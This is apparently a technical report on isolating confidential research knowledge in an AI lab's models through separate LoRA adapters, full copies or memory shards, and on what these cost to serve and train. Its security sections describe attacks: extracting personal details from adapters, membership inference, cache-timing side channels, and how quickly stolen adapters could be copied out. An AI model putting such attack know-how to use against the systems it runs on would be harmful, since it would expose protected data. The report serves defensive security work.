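The router can leave out Qᵢ because multiplying by it doesn't change a vector's length. With rank 32 and a layer 8,192 wide, Bᵢ has 262,144 numbers and Rᵢ has 1,024.

Some adapters make large corrections whatever the input. In one test, a single adapter had the largest average correction on every dataset. SEQR therefore adjusts each adapter's score using the mean and spread of its corrections on its own training data. Each compartment can calculate these separately.

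On ten language tasks with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, SEQR kept 93.5% of the right adapter's performance, while averaging all ten adapters kept 67.5%. Freezing A barely reduced accuracy. A lab would still have to guard the Rᵢ matrices as closely as the adapters, since they are calculated from weights trained on secrets.

*AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) also uses no trained router. It stores each adapter with numerical summaries (embeddings) of the documents the adapter was trained on. It compares each question with these embeddings, discards the adapters the user is not allowed to use, and blends the answers from the rest, weighted by similarity. On two datasets it matched or beat the best existing ways of mixing adapters. However, the embeddings come from the protected documents, so a central index of them would bring together material from every compartment.

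*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes another system, LOCKET, in which a secret key determines which adapter the model uses. LOCKET turns each key into a special token at the start of the prompt. A small network reads the model's internal state at that position and picks one adapter. The model's state at any position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so nothing the user types after the key, however cleverly worded, can change the choice. This is an improvement on models that try to judge permissions from the conversation.

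Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained separate adapters on European court cases, Yelp reviews and emails from the energy company Enron. They then hid personal details from the texts and had an attacker choose the right ones from lists of candidates. With the matching key, the attacker succeeded 29% of the time on both the court cases and the reviews, and 41% on the emails. With a key to another dataset, the success rate fell to between 4% and 10%.

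Drawing more text samples didn't help the attacker much either. In another test, the team raised the number of samples from 500 to 15,000. The number of personal details recovered with the right key rose from 3 to 46, but with a wrong key it never exceeded 3.

A stolen key works until the lab revokes it, which does not require retraining any adapter. LOCKET does not try to prevent misuse by authorised insiders.

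Many agents in a compartmented lab wouldn't need a router. When Dr. Chen logs in to the data-curation compartment, the server can look her up in a list and load the data-curation adapter. Jayaraman and colleagues' simplest design works this way. Security staff can read and check the list, which they can't do with a neural network.

### What the compartments still have in common

Separate adapters can leak through whatever the compartments share. LOCKET, for example, uses a fallback adapter for people who have no valid key. In the test with three datasets, this adapter was trained on all three after software had masked the personal details. It revealed little more than a wrong key did, and attacks on it succeeded 5% to 12% of the time.

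Shaaban and Elmahallawy had more success with a different attack, which tries to tell whether a particular record was in the fallback adapter's training data. They tested it only on the court cases. The attacker scored 0.63 with masking, where 0.5 is chance. Differential privacy lowered the score to 0.50.

Masking works much less well for a research lab than these numbers suggest. The software recognises names, dates and places, but no such tool can identify 0.0003 in a configuration file as the lab's best learning rate. A lab that trained a common baseline adapter on masked logs from all eight compartments would probably still be training it on confidential settings like that one.

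Badly labelled documents cause a similar leak. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and four specialist subjects. One subject was Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. When half of the data had no labels, they treated the unlabelled part as general text, so specialist material went into the base model. With the specialist adapters switched off, the base model performed as well on those subjects as a model trained on all the data did 85% of the way through its training. Filtering the data for separate models failed just as badly because it relied on the same labels.

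Roland and colleagues reduced that figure to 60% by giving each subject its own removable part of the network from the start of training, but this is still well short of separation. Nobody labels material like a lab's chat messages, meeting notes and half-finished scripts, so it would be safer to keep unlabelled material out of the common base model.

The separation between projects is also most likely to fail at the base model. Labs replace their base models regularly, and they may be tempted to train the next one on the logs of all eight research teams. If they do, every agent in the lab inherits the recipe, and the adapters no longer keep the projects apart. The team that assembles the training data could cause this with one decision, without anyone breaking a permission.

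Zhang and colleagues call strict partitioning of a model's weights impractical, because it is "nearly impossible" to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from general ability without damaging the model. Their objection applies fully to a lab that tries to compromise by putting only an adapter's general skills into the new base model and keeping the secrets out. It applies less to adapters that were separate from the beginning, since the lab never has to separate secrets from skills within them.

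Shared hardware creates less obvious leaks. To save work, serving software often stores the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. If two compartments share this cache, a very quick response can reveal that someone recently sent the same opening. An intruder could submit guessed configuration files and time the answers. Separate caches prevent this but make responses somewhat slower.

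An even simpler danger is a server that holds one base model and all eight adapters in memory. This is the cheap way to run adapters, but an intruder who takes over the server gets everything. Sharing a server also conflicts with RAND's rules for level 4. At that level, each compartment should have its own servers and its own copy of the base model, which gives up much of the saving.

People can also carry information between compartments. The engineers who run the adapter service may be able to load any adapter, and researchers who change teams take their ideas with them. Separate weights don't prevent this, but they let the lab apply its existing rules. When someone changes compartments, an administrator can change which adapter they load, and nobody has to work out what a shared model might reveal to them.

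### Full copies

Full copies give the same basic guarantee as adapters. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, where labels were complete, a separate copy for each subject scored about the same as adapters, both on the subjects it was meant to cover and on those it wasn't. The separation adapters provided was also much harder to undo than unlearning. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed subject reversed most of the effect of unlearning.

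A separate copy of the model needs no router, fallback adapter or common server, so it suits a compartment in its own locked building. An adapter can run there too if the lab also installs a base model, but the lab then has to resist the temptation to connect everything later. However, if the base model already contains the recipe when the lab duplicates it, all eight copies will contain it.

Removing a secret takes more work with a copy, because the lab has to go back to the original base model and retrain it on everything the compartment is still allowed to keep. Small compartments also have little data to train on. *DOMBA* (2024), a paper on access control for company models, found that training a separate model for each access level can make the models substantially less useful because each has limited data.

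### Separate memories

A memory shard can be just as secure if the system checks permissions before the model reads anything. If Dr. Chen's agent can't open the recipe team's notes, its context contains nothing from them. This guarantee is easy to understand and relies on ordinary file permissions.

Sun and colleagues note that systems that retrieve documents for a model often control access either by filtering the documents or by removing sensitive fields from the finished answer. Filtering the documents keeps secrets out of the model's context. Removing fields afterwards is much weaker, because the model has already read the secrets and can repeat them in a paraphrase or a default setting that the removal step doesn't recognise.

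Jayaraman and colleagues likewise say that retrieval systems have to enforce access controls in the search engine that fetches the documents. A mistake there can undo careful work elsewhere. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, warn that fine-tuned models can leak confidential training data to unauthorised users, and that adding retrieval increases the risk. The CamoLeak attack on GitHub's assistant worked through this kind of retrieval.

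Writing to memory needs as much control as reading from it. Suppose a senior researcher's agent has clearance for both the recipe and data curation. It reads a note about the learning schedule, then saves a summary of its day, including the schedule, in the data-curation shard. Dr. Chen's agent finds the summary there and learns a secret from the recipe compartment, even though every read and write was allowed.

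Since the 1970s, military computer security has had a rule that a program which has read secret material may not write to anywhere less secret. For AI agents, the simplest version is to start a fresh session for each compartment and let it write only to that compartment's shard. A process like Anthropic's "dreaming" would also have to run separately inside each compartment.

Adapters and copies have this problem too. If the agent's summary ends up in the data-curation logs, the next round of training will put the learning schedule into the data-curation weights. With a memory shard, a person can at least delete the note that contains the schedule and any later notes that repeat it.

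### Is a small file easier to steal?

Splitting what the lab has learned into separate adapters also makes it quicker to steal, because each adapter is much smaller than the base model. At rank 32, an adapter for the fictional lab's trillion-parameter model would have roughly eight billion weights, if all the model's matrices were like the 8,192-by-8,192 example. At two bytes per weight, the adapter would take up about 16 gigabytes and the base model 2,000 gigabytes. An intruder who could copy out 100 gigabytes a day unnoticed could steal the adapter in less than four hours, compared with 20 days for the base model.

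Shaaban and Elmahallawy consider it an advantage that sensitive knowledge is "confined to adapter artifacts", since a lab then knows which files to protect. But a thief would also know which files to take, and their contents are concentrated because everything in an adapter comes from training on one compartment's work. Larger adapters also seem to hold more sensitive knowledge. When the team raised the rank from 4 to 16, the share of hidden personal details that an attacker with the right key identified rose from 20% to 35%.

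An adapter is of limited use without the model it was trained for, since it contains only changes to that model's weights. Someone who has both can ask the same questions with the adapter on and off and compare the answers. If the base model's weights are public, anyone who steals an adapter can do this. A lab with a private base model should store the adapters and the base under different keys, so that one break-in doesn't expose both.

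A stolen full copy is worse than a stolen adapter in one respect, because the thief gets a working frontier model along with the compartment's secrets. A full copy is much harder to steal unnoticed, but keeping eight copies in eight places gives a thief eight chances to steal the base model.

Memory shards are the easiest format for the lab to inspect and correct, but for the most valuable research secrets they are also the easiest for a thief to exploit. A note that records the best learning schedule may be a few hundred bytes long, and a thief can read it without any model.

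## What do separate adapters and copies cost to train, run and maintain?

Running eight separate learners can cost little more than running one, or about eight times as much, depending mainly on whether agents in different compartments can use the same servers at the same time.

### Batching

To produce one token, a server reads the model's weights from memory and multiplies them by the numbers that represent the text so far. The reading usually takes longer than the multiplying, so servers answer many requests in one pass, a technique called batching. The server reads each weight matrix once and uses it for every request in the batch.

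Suppose the fictional lab's server (in practice a group of machines, since a trillion weights won't fit on one chip) takes 20 milliseconds to read the whole model. It produces 50 tokens a second when handling one request and 3,200 when handling 64 at once, ignoring the time for multiplication.

Full copies split requests into smaller batches. If the 64 requests come evenly from eight compartments, each compartment's copy has only eight to batch. Even if one server could hold all eight copies, it would have to read eight sets of weights to give every agent one token, and its output would fall to 400 tokens a second. The lab would need eight servers to get back to 3,200.

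Adapters mostly avoid this problem because the server can calculate an adapted layer in two parts:

(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

Every compartment uses the same W, so the server computes Wx for the whole batch at once, then adds each request's own correction, BAx. With a rank-32 adapter, the correction takes less than 1% as many multiplications as Wx. But requests with different adapters can't share one ordinary batched multiplication for the correction, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out, so the server needs special software to compute it. The lab could instead add BA to W beforehand. The merged model would run as fast as the base model, but it would be a full copy.

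Servers already keep a separate store of intermediate results (a KV cache) for each request. They can treat an adapter in much the same way, loading it when a request needs it and dropping it afterwards. If all continual learning went into adapters, a company could keep each customer's learning separate and still batch their requests together. Companies therefore have a strong practical reason to start with adapters, if an adapter can hold what the agents need to learn.

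The argument is weaker for a lab with very busy compartments. When many agents work on one problem, they all need the same updated weights and can fill a batch by themselves. This is unusual for a public chatbot, but a research compartment could easily run hundreds of agents at once. A full copy would then cost hardly more per token than a shared base model.

### Serving many adapters from one base model

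Two systems from 2023, Punica and S-LoRA, made this kind of serving practical. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), Punica's main contribution was a program for graphics chips (GPUs) that batches requests for different adapters. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) also manages memory, keeping all the adapters in the server's main memory and copying only those needed for the current batch onto the GPU. It also checks the queue and fetches adapters for the next batch early.

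S-LoRA stores adapters and KV caches in one pool of GPU memory, divided into pages of equal size. A cache tensor for a 100-token prompt takes 100 pages, and a rank-32 adapter matrix takes 32.

S-LoRA, running a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU, answered 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Its speed hardly changed because only the adapters in the current batch add work. Five full copies of the model on the same GPU answered 2.04 requests a second, and 100 copies didn't fit. The gap was much smaller with just two copies of a 13-billion-parameter model, where S-LoRA answered 4.49 requests a second and the copies answered 3.83.

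Standard serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang now include multi-adapter serving, and researchers keep publishing faster versions. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reviewed 62 systems and found that their reported throughput gains over "vLLM" ranged from a few percent to 57.9 times. These gains can't be ranked because the papers used "vLLM" for at least five different baselines, including vLLM's own multi-adapter mode and full model copies that the server had to swap in and out. The largest reported gains are therefore a poor guide to what a lab would save.

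The typical system in the review used 20 adapters in its main test, so eight is an easy load. But in the tests in *LoRazor* (2026), vLLM's throughput fell as requests used more different adapters. LoRazor, which stops applying an adapter partway through some requests, reached up to 3.02 times vLLM's throughput with 128 adapters, but the gain with four was only 4% to 12%. *LoRAForge* (2026) compressed 85 adapters for two base models on one chip, which raised throughput under heavy load from 243 to 374 tokens a second. The median wait for a first token fell from 41.7 seconds to 24.0, which is still very long.

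Waiting times can also jump once more adapters are in use than fit in the GPU memory set aside for them. The server then has to stop and fetch one, which delays everyone's requests. *CLIMB*, by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, calls this a "residency cliff". A lab with eight adapters can avoid it by keeping all of them loaded.

Even a few adapters slow a model down somewhat. *MinT* (2026), a report from Mind Lab on its system for training and serving adapters, compares models that keep the adapter separate with models that have it merged in. After warming up, the separate version generated text 24% more slowly with a four-billion-parameter model and 17% more slowly with a 30-billion-parameter one. A lab would usually accept that to avoid running eight sets of servers, but the slowdown matters for agents that work for hours.

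### The fictional lab's storage bill

At one byte per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB, so eight full copies take up 8 TB. If each adapter has 0.5% as many weights as the base model and uses two bytes per weight, it takes up 10 GB. Eight adapters take up 80 GB, or 1.08 TB with one base model.

The 0.5% matches common practice with small models. Kliukovkin collected data on 7,051 public adapters and found that the median file for an eight-billion-parameter model was 160 MiB. At four bytes per weight, that is about 42 million weights, or 0.5% of the model. A higher rank would take more storage: at 0.78%, as in the rank-32 example, the eight adapters would take up 125 GB.

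These totals cover one running instance of each model and leave out the KV caches. A busy lab would run many instances of its base model, and then the number of requests matters more than the number of adapters.

Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides many of the weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. An adapter that corrects every expert can be large. MinT's rank-16 adapter for a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind was 2.8% of the size of the base model. At that share, the fictional lab's eight adapters would take up 448 GB, bringing the total to 1.45 TB, still less than a fifth of the 8 TB for full copies. A lab can save memory by leaving the experts without adapters, as *Training Thousands of LoRA Adapters at Once* (2026) did, but the adapter then has fewer places to store what it learns.

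Batching also saves less with a mixture-of-experts model when there are few requests. Suppose each token uses 8 of 256 experts, chosen at random. A shared batch of 64 requests would need about 87% of the experts, while eight separate batches of eight would need about 22% each. Eight full copies would therefore read about twice as much expert data in total as one shared model, rather than eight times as much. They would still need 8 TB of memory, because the next token might need any expert. Only three of the 62 systems in Kliukovkin's review were built for mixture-of-experts models, so the published speeds are weaker evidence for a lab that uses one.

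Full copies waste the most memory in compartments that few agents are using. If only two agents are working in a compartment overnight, its copy still occupies 1 TB of expensive memory. The lab could unload the copy, but loading it again would take much longer than loading a 10 GB adapter.

### Training several learners at once

A full copy needs even more memory to train than to run. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight. A typical set-up also stores the weight at two levels of precision, along with its gradient, the number the algorithm uses to work out which way to change the weight. This comes to about 16 bytes per weight, so training a copy with a trillion weights takes about 16 TB before counting the data. Training an adapter with five billion weights takes about 80 GB plus the memory for a frozen base model, which all eight adapters can share.

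The saving in computing is much smaller, because every example still has to pass forwards and backwards through the whole base model. Freezing the base skips only the calculation of its weights' gradients, about a third of the work. Splitting the logs into eight parts adds little computing, since each log trains one adapter instead of one shared model.

Sharing a base model also uses hardware that would otherwise sit idle. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and trains to make high-scoring attempts more likely. While the model waits for its code to run, the accelerators are mostly idle. *MARLaaS* (2026) found that training one customer's model at a time left accelerators badly underused, especially on tasks where the model used tools.

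Several groups have filled those gaps by training adapters side by side. MinT ran three reinforcement learning jobs at once on a shared base model. The jobs finished 1.77 times as fast as in sequence with a four-billion-parameter model and 1.45 times as fast with a 30-billion-parameter one, and peak memory didn't rise. In *tLoRA* (2026), training adapters together raised throughput by 38%.

Trajectory, a company that works on continual learning, reported a larger gain with SkyRL, an open-source training library. It trained eight adapters at once on school maths problems, using a small model with four billion parameters, and finished 2.81 times as fast as a system that ran the experiments one after another. Each experiment took longer than it would have alone, as the average step rose from 191 seconds to 500. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and two runs, training was 1.28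 times as fast. SkyRL (2026) included multi-adapter training in its July release.

Most of Trajectory's gain came from generating attempts for several adapters together. The training step still handled one adapter at a time, while the others stayed in main memory. *Training Thousands of LoRA Adapters at Once* describes a way to train many adapters in the same step. In its test with 1,536 adapters on a 35-billion-parameter model, a step took less than three minutes.

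A shared trainer can also mix up its users' data. *Multi-LoRA Megatron + Tinker API* (erictang000, 2026) documents a bug in an early version of SkyRL's code. When the trainer switched between adapters, it saved each adapter's weights but not its gradients, so it could apply an update calculated from one user's data to another user's adapter. A review caught this before release, and the trainer now saves the gradients too. Later testing found that all the adapters shared a single step counter, so training one distorted the updates to the others. The developers fixed that as well.

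In the fictional lab, the first bug could have written the recipe team's learning into Dr. Chen's adapter without anyone breaking an access rule. The lab could probably catch such a bug by training two adapters in turn and comparing each with the same adapter trained alone. It would need to repeat the test whenever the training software changed.

### New base models and new safety tests

When the lab replaces its base model, the old adapters don't work with the new one. MinT checks that an adapter matches the loaded base model before running it. The fictional lab would have to retrain all eight adapters, so each compartment has to keep its logs. The lab would also have to retrain full copies, but it could keep its memory shards because the new model can read the old notes.

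A shared learner would also need retraining on all eight compartments' logs, so the computing bill would be similar. Separate learners mostly add staff time, because someone with the right clearance has to run and check each job. The old base model also has to stay in service until the slowest compartment has moved to the new one, which temporarily raises memory use from 1 TB to 2 TB.

Everyday updates are faster with adapters. In MinT's test with the 30-billion-parameter model, loading a new adapter took 46 seconds, while producing and loading a full model with the adapter folded in took 402 seconds. A lab that trains its agents every night would spend about six extra minutes per compartment each night if it used full models.

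Every variant also needs access control, routing, monitoring and version records, according to Baseten, a company that sells model hosting. The list is partly a sales pitch, but a lab with eight learners would certainly need to know which one produced a faulty experiment.

Safety testing could easily become the larger burden. Eight adapters that change every night produce 2,920 new versions a year, compared with 365 for one shared model. A lab can't assume that the base model's test results still hold for any of these versions. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* calls for training methods that would make it much harder for fine-tuning to override a model's character as an assistant. Until those methods exist, a lab has good reason to test each adapter.

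There seem to be no published figures for the cost of testing separate adapters and copies. A lab could run a short automated test on every version and keep the full tests for weekly releases or unusually large changes. A shared model that keeps learning needs fewer tests, but each one has to cover the work of all eight compartments. Using two adapters together creates another version to test, because the model may behave differently with both than with either one alone.

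### When compartments can't share hardware

Almost all of the serving savings come from running eight adapters with one base model. RAND's level 4 rule against shared resources lists databases, file systems and services. It doesn't mention GPUs, but a program that answers requests from all eight compartments is clearly a shared service.

A lab might still run several compartments on the same physical machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe level 4 systems in which the operating system, or software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, keeps compartments apart. Two compartments could then split a large computer, but each would need its own serving program and its own copy of the base model in memory, and the lab couldn't batch their requests together.

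| Which compartments share a server | Base model plus eight adapters | Eight full copies |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1.08 TB | 8 TB |
| Six share, two are separate | 3.08 TB | 8 TB |
| None | 8.08 TB | 8 TB |

With full separation, adapters take slightly more memory to serve than full copies, and they run a little more slowly unless each compartment folds its adapter into its base model. They still make training much cheaper, because each compartment needs about 80 GB for training state instead of the 16 TB a full copy needs. The nightly update is also much smaller. A lab at level 4 could therefore still prefer adapters for training and updates, but not to save money on serving.

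How much extra hardware separation requires depends on how busy the compartments are. If compartment i has enough work for dᵢ servers, the lab needs:

- with sharing: d₁ + d₂ + … + d₈, rounded up
- without sharing: each dᵢ rounded up, then added together

If each of the eight compartments has enough work for 2.5 servers, the lab needs 20 servers with sharing and 24 without, or 20% more. If each has enough work for only a fifth of a server, the lab needs two with sharing and eight without. The true gap is somewhat larger, because compartments that share can use each other's spare capacity when they are busy at different times. A lab that runs thousands of research agents is likely to be closer to the first case, at least in its main compartments, so strict separation may cost it much less than the eightfold increase suggests.

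The rule also applies only to high-sensitivity compartments. The fictional lab could isolate the training recipe and architecture compartments and let the other six share a server. This would bring the memory to 3.08 TB, nearly three times what full sharing needs but well under half what eight copies need.

If the lab kept one common server for the base model and ran each adapter on its own compartment's machines, the common server would still see data from every compartment. It would compute Wx while each compartment added BAx, and x carries information about the prompt. Only one of the 62 systems in Kliukovkin's review had trust as a design goal, and it tried to protect this kind of intermediate data. None of the 62 prevented one user's workload from slowing down another's or dealt with untrusted adapters, so installing one of them would not be enough to keep the compartments separate.

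RAND's stricter levels add costs beyond storage. Level 4 calls for an independent security assessment of each compartment and for frequent replacement of hardware in critical environments. Level 5 also separates the top compartments' supply chains. The recipe team's chips might then come from a different manufacturer than the architecture team's, and engineers would have to get the same base model, training code and adapters working on both.

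## Can an adapter learn as much as a fully updated model?

An adapter learns nearly as much as a fully updated model from the amounts of data that companies usually fine-tune on, as long as its settings are right. It falls behind when it is trained on billions of tokens. A busy research compartment could produce that much text in about a week, so whether an adapter can keep up in a lab depends heavily on what the lab trains it on.

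### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, as a lab would in a model copy or a shared learner. The best-known evidence that LoRA can't match it comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, on code and maths in two ways. In continued pretraining, the model read up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. In instruction fine-tuning, it made several passes over a much smaller set of questions and answers. The team tried ranks of 16, 64 and 256 and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. These are the best scores, on short programming problems for the code training and school maths problems for the maths training:

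| Training data | Rank-256 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Python code, 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw maths web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Coding questions and answers, 73 million tokens | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Maths questions and answers, 103 million tokens | 63.4% | 64.2% |

After 20 billion tokens of code, the adapter was about as good as full fine-tuning after 4 billion. It caught up on questions and answers, but needed an unusually high rank to catch up on coding. After four passes, it had reached only 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. Biderman and colleagues also found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning have 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, which may explain part of the gap.

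Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, reports more favourable results for adapters. The AI company trained adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using public datasets of instructions and worked reasoning. High-rank adapters learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then learned more slowly after a number of steps that depended on their rank, apparently because they were running out of capacity.

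Adapters also did worse when they covered only the attention layers, even with the same number of weights. They worked best on the MLP layers, which hold most of a model's weights. In one test with 10,000 examples, large training batches hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) partly revises the finding about large batches, which did no harm when the batch size was well chosen. Plain LoRA also competed strongly with its supposedly improved variants when it was properly tuned.

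The broadest comparison from 2026 is *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) of the model-hosting company Baseten. They trained nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customers' tasks, with 5,000 examples per task. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as adapters in all 72 matched comparisons, but rank-64 adapters typically achieved 98% of its improvement. The gap was smaller for larger models, and it stayed small in more limited tests of models with 80 and 235 billion parameters. Raising the rank from 64 to 128 barely helped. But 5,000 examples are too few to reach an adapter's capacity, so this is weak evidence about how well adapters would work for a lab that trains on months of work.

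Poor training settings can by themselves create a gap between an adapter and a fully updated model. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which tested models on judging the safety of prompts, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. The experimenters had fixed both learning rates in advance, and both were four times too high. On validation data, this mistake lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. A lab with eight adapters would have to get the learning rate right for each one.

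Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structures, even when their scores match. A lab should therefore test an adapter on more than the task it was trained on.

### Why reinforcement learning needs less room

Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths problems. The lab attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning supplies. In supervised training, the model can learn something from every token of the correct text. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, it writes thousands of tokens and then receives one score, which carries at most one bit if it is pass-or-fail.

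One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At a limit of one bit per attempt, the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model has three million weights, more than enough to store that much information. The one-bit limit may not apply to other algorithms, such as those that train a model to predict what it will observe.

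By the same argument, reinforcement learning is a slow way to teach facts. In the fictional lab, the training-recipe agent failed forty times before it found the better learning schedule. If it scored each run as a pass or a fail, it got at most 41 bits from the 41 runs, far less than a short written account of the discovery contains.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, compared supervised training with reinforcement learning by planting random codes in the training data and training the same rank-4 adapter with each method. The adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes under supervised training, but none under reinforcement learning. Even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 guesses were right, so it was almost never rewarded for the correct answer.

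Reinforcement learning can store answers the model already tends to give. On three-digit addition, where the base model was right 77% of the time, reinforcement learning stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples, compared with 193 bits for supervised training at about the same accuracy.

A lab could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its agents better at debugging or planning experiments, and supervised training to teach them particular findings. An adapter trained with reinforcement learning should contain fewer secrets word for word, but a secret setting that agents often try, and that keeps earning high scores, could still get into its weights.

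### How much fits in an adapter?

To measure capacity, Tan and colleagues trained adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to exploit. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They counted the stored bits like this:

stored bits = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x)), where ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x)

p(x) is the probability the trained model assigns to sequence x, and ℓ(x) is the number of bits needed to encode x using the model. If the model predicts the whole sequence with certainty, ℓ(x) is zero and all 704 bits count as stored.

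On a tiny model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. On Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits and were still improving when training stopped. The study included no larger models, so applying these figures to a trillion-parameter model is a big extrapolation.

At 2 bits per weight, the fictional lab's adapter of five billion weights could hold 10 billion bits, or 1.25 GB. A written training recipe is much smaller. For example, O'Neill and colleagues' paper, a detailed guide to learning rates, batch sizes and adapter settings, is about 106,000 characters long, or roughly 0.1 MB. The adapter could hold nearly 12,000 documents of that length.

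Raw logs would fill the adapter much sooner. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that ordinary training text contains about one bit of information per token, because a model can already predict much of it. At that rate, the adapter could memorise about 10 billion tokens. If 300 agents in one compartment each write 50 tokens a second nonstop, they produce 1.3 billion tokens a day and reach that limit in eight days. The adapter would stay useful for longer, because it doesn't need to memorise every word to learn from a log. But a lab that wants an adapter to last for months should select what goes into it.

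This arithmetic also fits some of Biderman and colleagues' results. Their rank-256 adapter had about 640 million weights, enough to store roughly 1.3 billion bits, while the 20 billion tokens of code contained perhaps 20 billion bits. The arithmetic doesn't explain why the rank-64 adapter did so badly on 73 million tokens of coding questions, which should have fitted easily, so something besides storage must have limited it.

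### Storing a recipe and reasoning with it

An agent that can recite the recipe team's learning schedule may still fail to notice that a new batch size makes the schedule unsuitable. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this difference between storing knowledge and using it. In the test closest to a lab's needs, they trained adapters on 15 recent machine-learning papers and asked questions ranging from simple recall to the logic of the papers' arguments.

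Training on the papers' raw text worked poorly. Adding generated question-answer pairs, summaries and rewritten passages more than doubled Llama 3.1's score. For Qwen3, question-answer pairs with summaries worked best and raised the score by about a quarter. A lab would therefore need to turn its findings into many varied examples before training on them.

Back and colleagues also used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Without the text, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 26.1%, about what guessing would give. It scored 44.1% with an adapter trained on the text and 72.9% with the text in its context. With the text in context, the model can compare distant passages and recheck details, whereas with only the adapter it has to retrieve the relevant facts using the question alone.

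A lab can give an agent both the text and an adapter, but this doesn't always help. Adding a single adapter to the text lowered Qwen3's score to 67.5%, while adding a combination of three smaller adapters, each trained on part of the text, raised it to 76.3%. For an exact recipe, a note in the memory shard looks like the safer choice, at least while the note is short enough to read.

### Learning over months

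After months of work, an agent's notes and conversations won't fit in its context. Coding assistants often handle this with compaction, where the model summarises the conversation so far and continues from the summary. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, May 2026) compared repeated compaction with training an adapter.

They generated ten software-development conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens. For compaction, they cut each conversation to a sixth of its length and added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project, and they did this three times. For the adapter, Claude Sonnet 4 extracted facts from the original conversation and all the later work, then wrote about 20 short dialogues on each fact. They trained a rank-16 adapter for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on these dialogues for about an hour and a half.

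The experimenters then asked 1,146 questions about the original conversations. The model got 80.4% right with the adapter and nothing in its context, and 36.8% with the summaries. It scored 90.1% with the whole original conversation in context, and 11.8% with neither the conversation nor an adapter. On project facts such as configuration values, which are the most like a research secret, it scored 78.2% with the adapter and 31.5% with the summaries.

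These differences are large, but repeated summarising is a weak baseline. A memory shard can keep the original notes and let the agent search them, which Dennis and colleagues didn't test. The questions also tested recall, in the same format as the training dialogues. The simulated work was software development, which is only an analogy for AI research.

The adapter also had an important advantage because Dennis and colleagues trained a fresh one on all the facts so far each time the project grew. These adapters scored between 80% and 82%, but this doesn't show how well a single adapter would do if a lab updated it every night using only the new material.

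### Catastrophic forgetting

Such an adapter can lose what it learned earlier. Training changes the weights to reduce the error on the current data, but older knowledge depends on the same weights, and nothing protects that knowledge unless the training includes old examples or some other safeguard. Coleman, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning*, describe this as a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones. They warn that adapters remain vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting.

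A study from June, by Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, shows how much this can vary. They took three models of about one billion parameters and trained one rank-8 adapter for each on three tasks in turn: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions, and arithmetic. Each task had 500 examples, and the training never went back to earlier ones. They measured forgetting on the first two tasks:

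backward transfer = average of (final score − score just after learning the task)

Performance on the earlier tasks fell by 19.3 percentage points for Gemma and 5.2 for Llama, but rose by 3.0 for Qwen. Training on arithmetic also made all three models worse at arithmetic, possibly because the training answers gave only the final number, which made the models less likely to work through the problem. The team didn't tune the settings, and these models are very small, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how a frontier model would perform.

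Paula and colleagues also measured how far each model's predictions on a fixed set of questions had shifted from its base model's. Larger shifts generally went with lower accuracy, but the link was weak when they reversed the order of the tasks. A lab could use this measurement as an easy warning sign, but it would still need to test its agents on old work.

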